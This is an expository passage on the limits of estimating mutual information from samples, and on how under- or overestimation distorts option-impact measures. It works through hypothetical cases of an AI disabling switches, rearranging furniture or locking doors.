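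A stricter version of the theorem assumes that the program has the exact probability of each combination of plan and outcome, but must estimate from N samples how often each plan and each outcome occurs overall. The program then cannot guarantee more than ln N nats, so certifying 40 bits takes at least 2⁴⁰ samples, or about 1.1 trillion. At one per minute, collecting them would take about two million years. McAllester and Stratos call this setting awkward, but *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) also concludes, for mutual information in general, that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of bits.

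McAllester and Stratos also found an error in a published proof that one popular estimator needs only polynomially many samples. The estimator's formula contains the average of an exponential, which can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the data. Garg and colleagues got almost unlimited values from a baseline that uses this formula.

The limit applies only to methods that have to work for every distribution. Someone who knows that the 40 switches are independent can test each one in 40 trials. The limit also doesn't apply to hashing-based counts, which use the rules of the environment instead of samples. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them. In their experiments this gave realistic values when mutual information was large, but the result is neither a lower nor an upper bound.

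### Subtracting one estimate from another

Suppose an option-impact measure relies on an estimator that is always too low, by e₀ bits in the baseline and by e₁ bits after the action. Then

estimated loss = true loss − e₀ + e₁

If the two errors are equal, they cancel, but if the estimator underestimates the baseline by more, the estimated loss is too small. For example, if an AI system disables 30 of the 40 light switches, the person's options fall from 40 bits to 10, but an estimator with a ceiling of 10 bits may return 10 both times and show no loss.

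The error can also make a harmless action look bad. Suppose the AI rearranges the furniture and the person keeps 8 bits of options. The estimator has a lot of data on the old arrangement and gives 7.5 bits, but it has little data on the new one and gives 5. The AI receives a 2.5-bit penalty even though the person has lost no options. In each of these examples, both estimates are valid lower bounds.

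To guarantee that a loss is small, a designer needs an upper bound on the baseline and a lower bound on what remains. Both are easy to find for the person in the office. With eight rooms, they have at most 3 bits of options, and if they can still choose between two rooms after the AI locks the door, they have at least 1 bit left. The loss is therefore at most 2 bits, which in this case is also the exact loss.

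In larger environments, the upper bound is usually too loose. The state of the building with 100 lockable doors contains at least 100 bits. Suppose the person has keys to only five of the doors, stands within reach of all five, and can change nothing else, so they have 5 bits of options. A designer who knows only the size of the state cannot rule out a loss of 95 bits or more, even when the AI has done nothing to restrict the person. Tightening the bound requires knowing what the person cannot do, such as which doors they have no key for. Samples of what they have done do not provide this knowledge.
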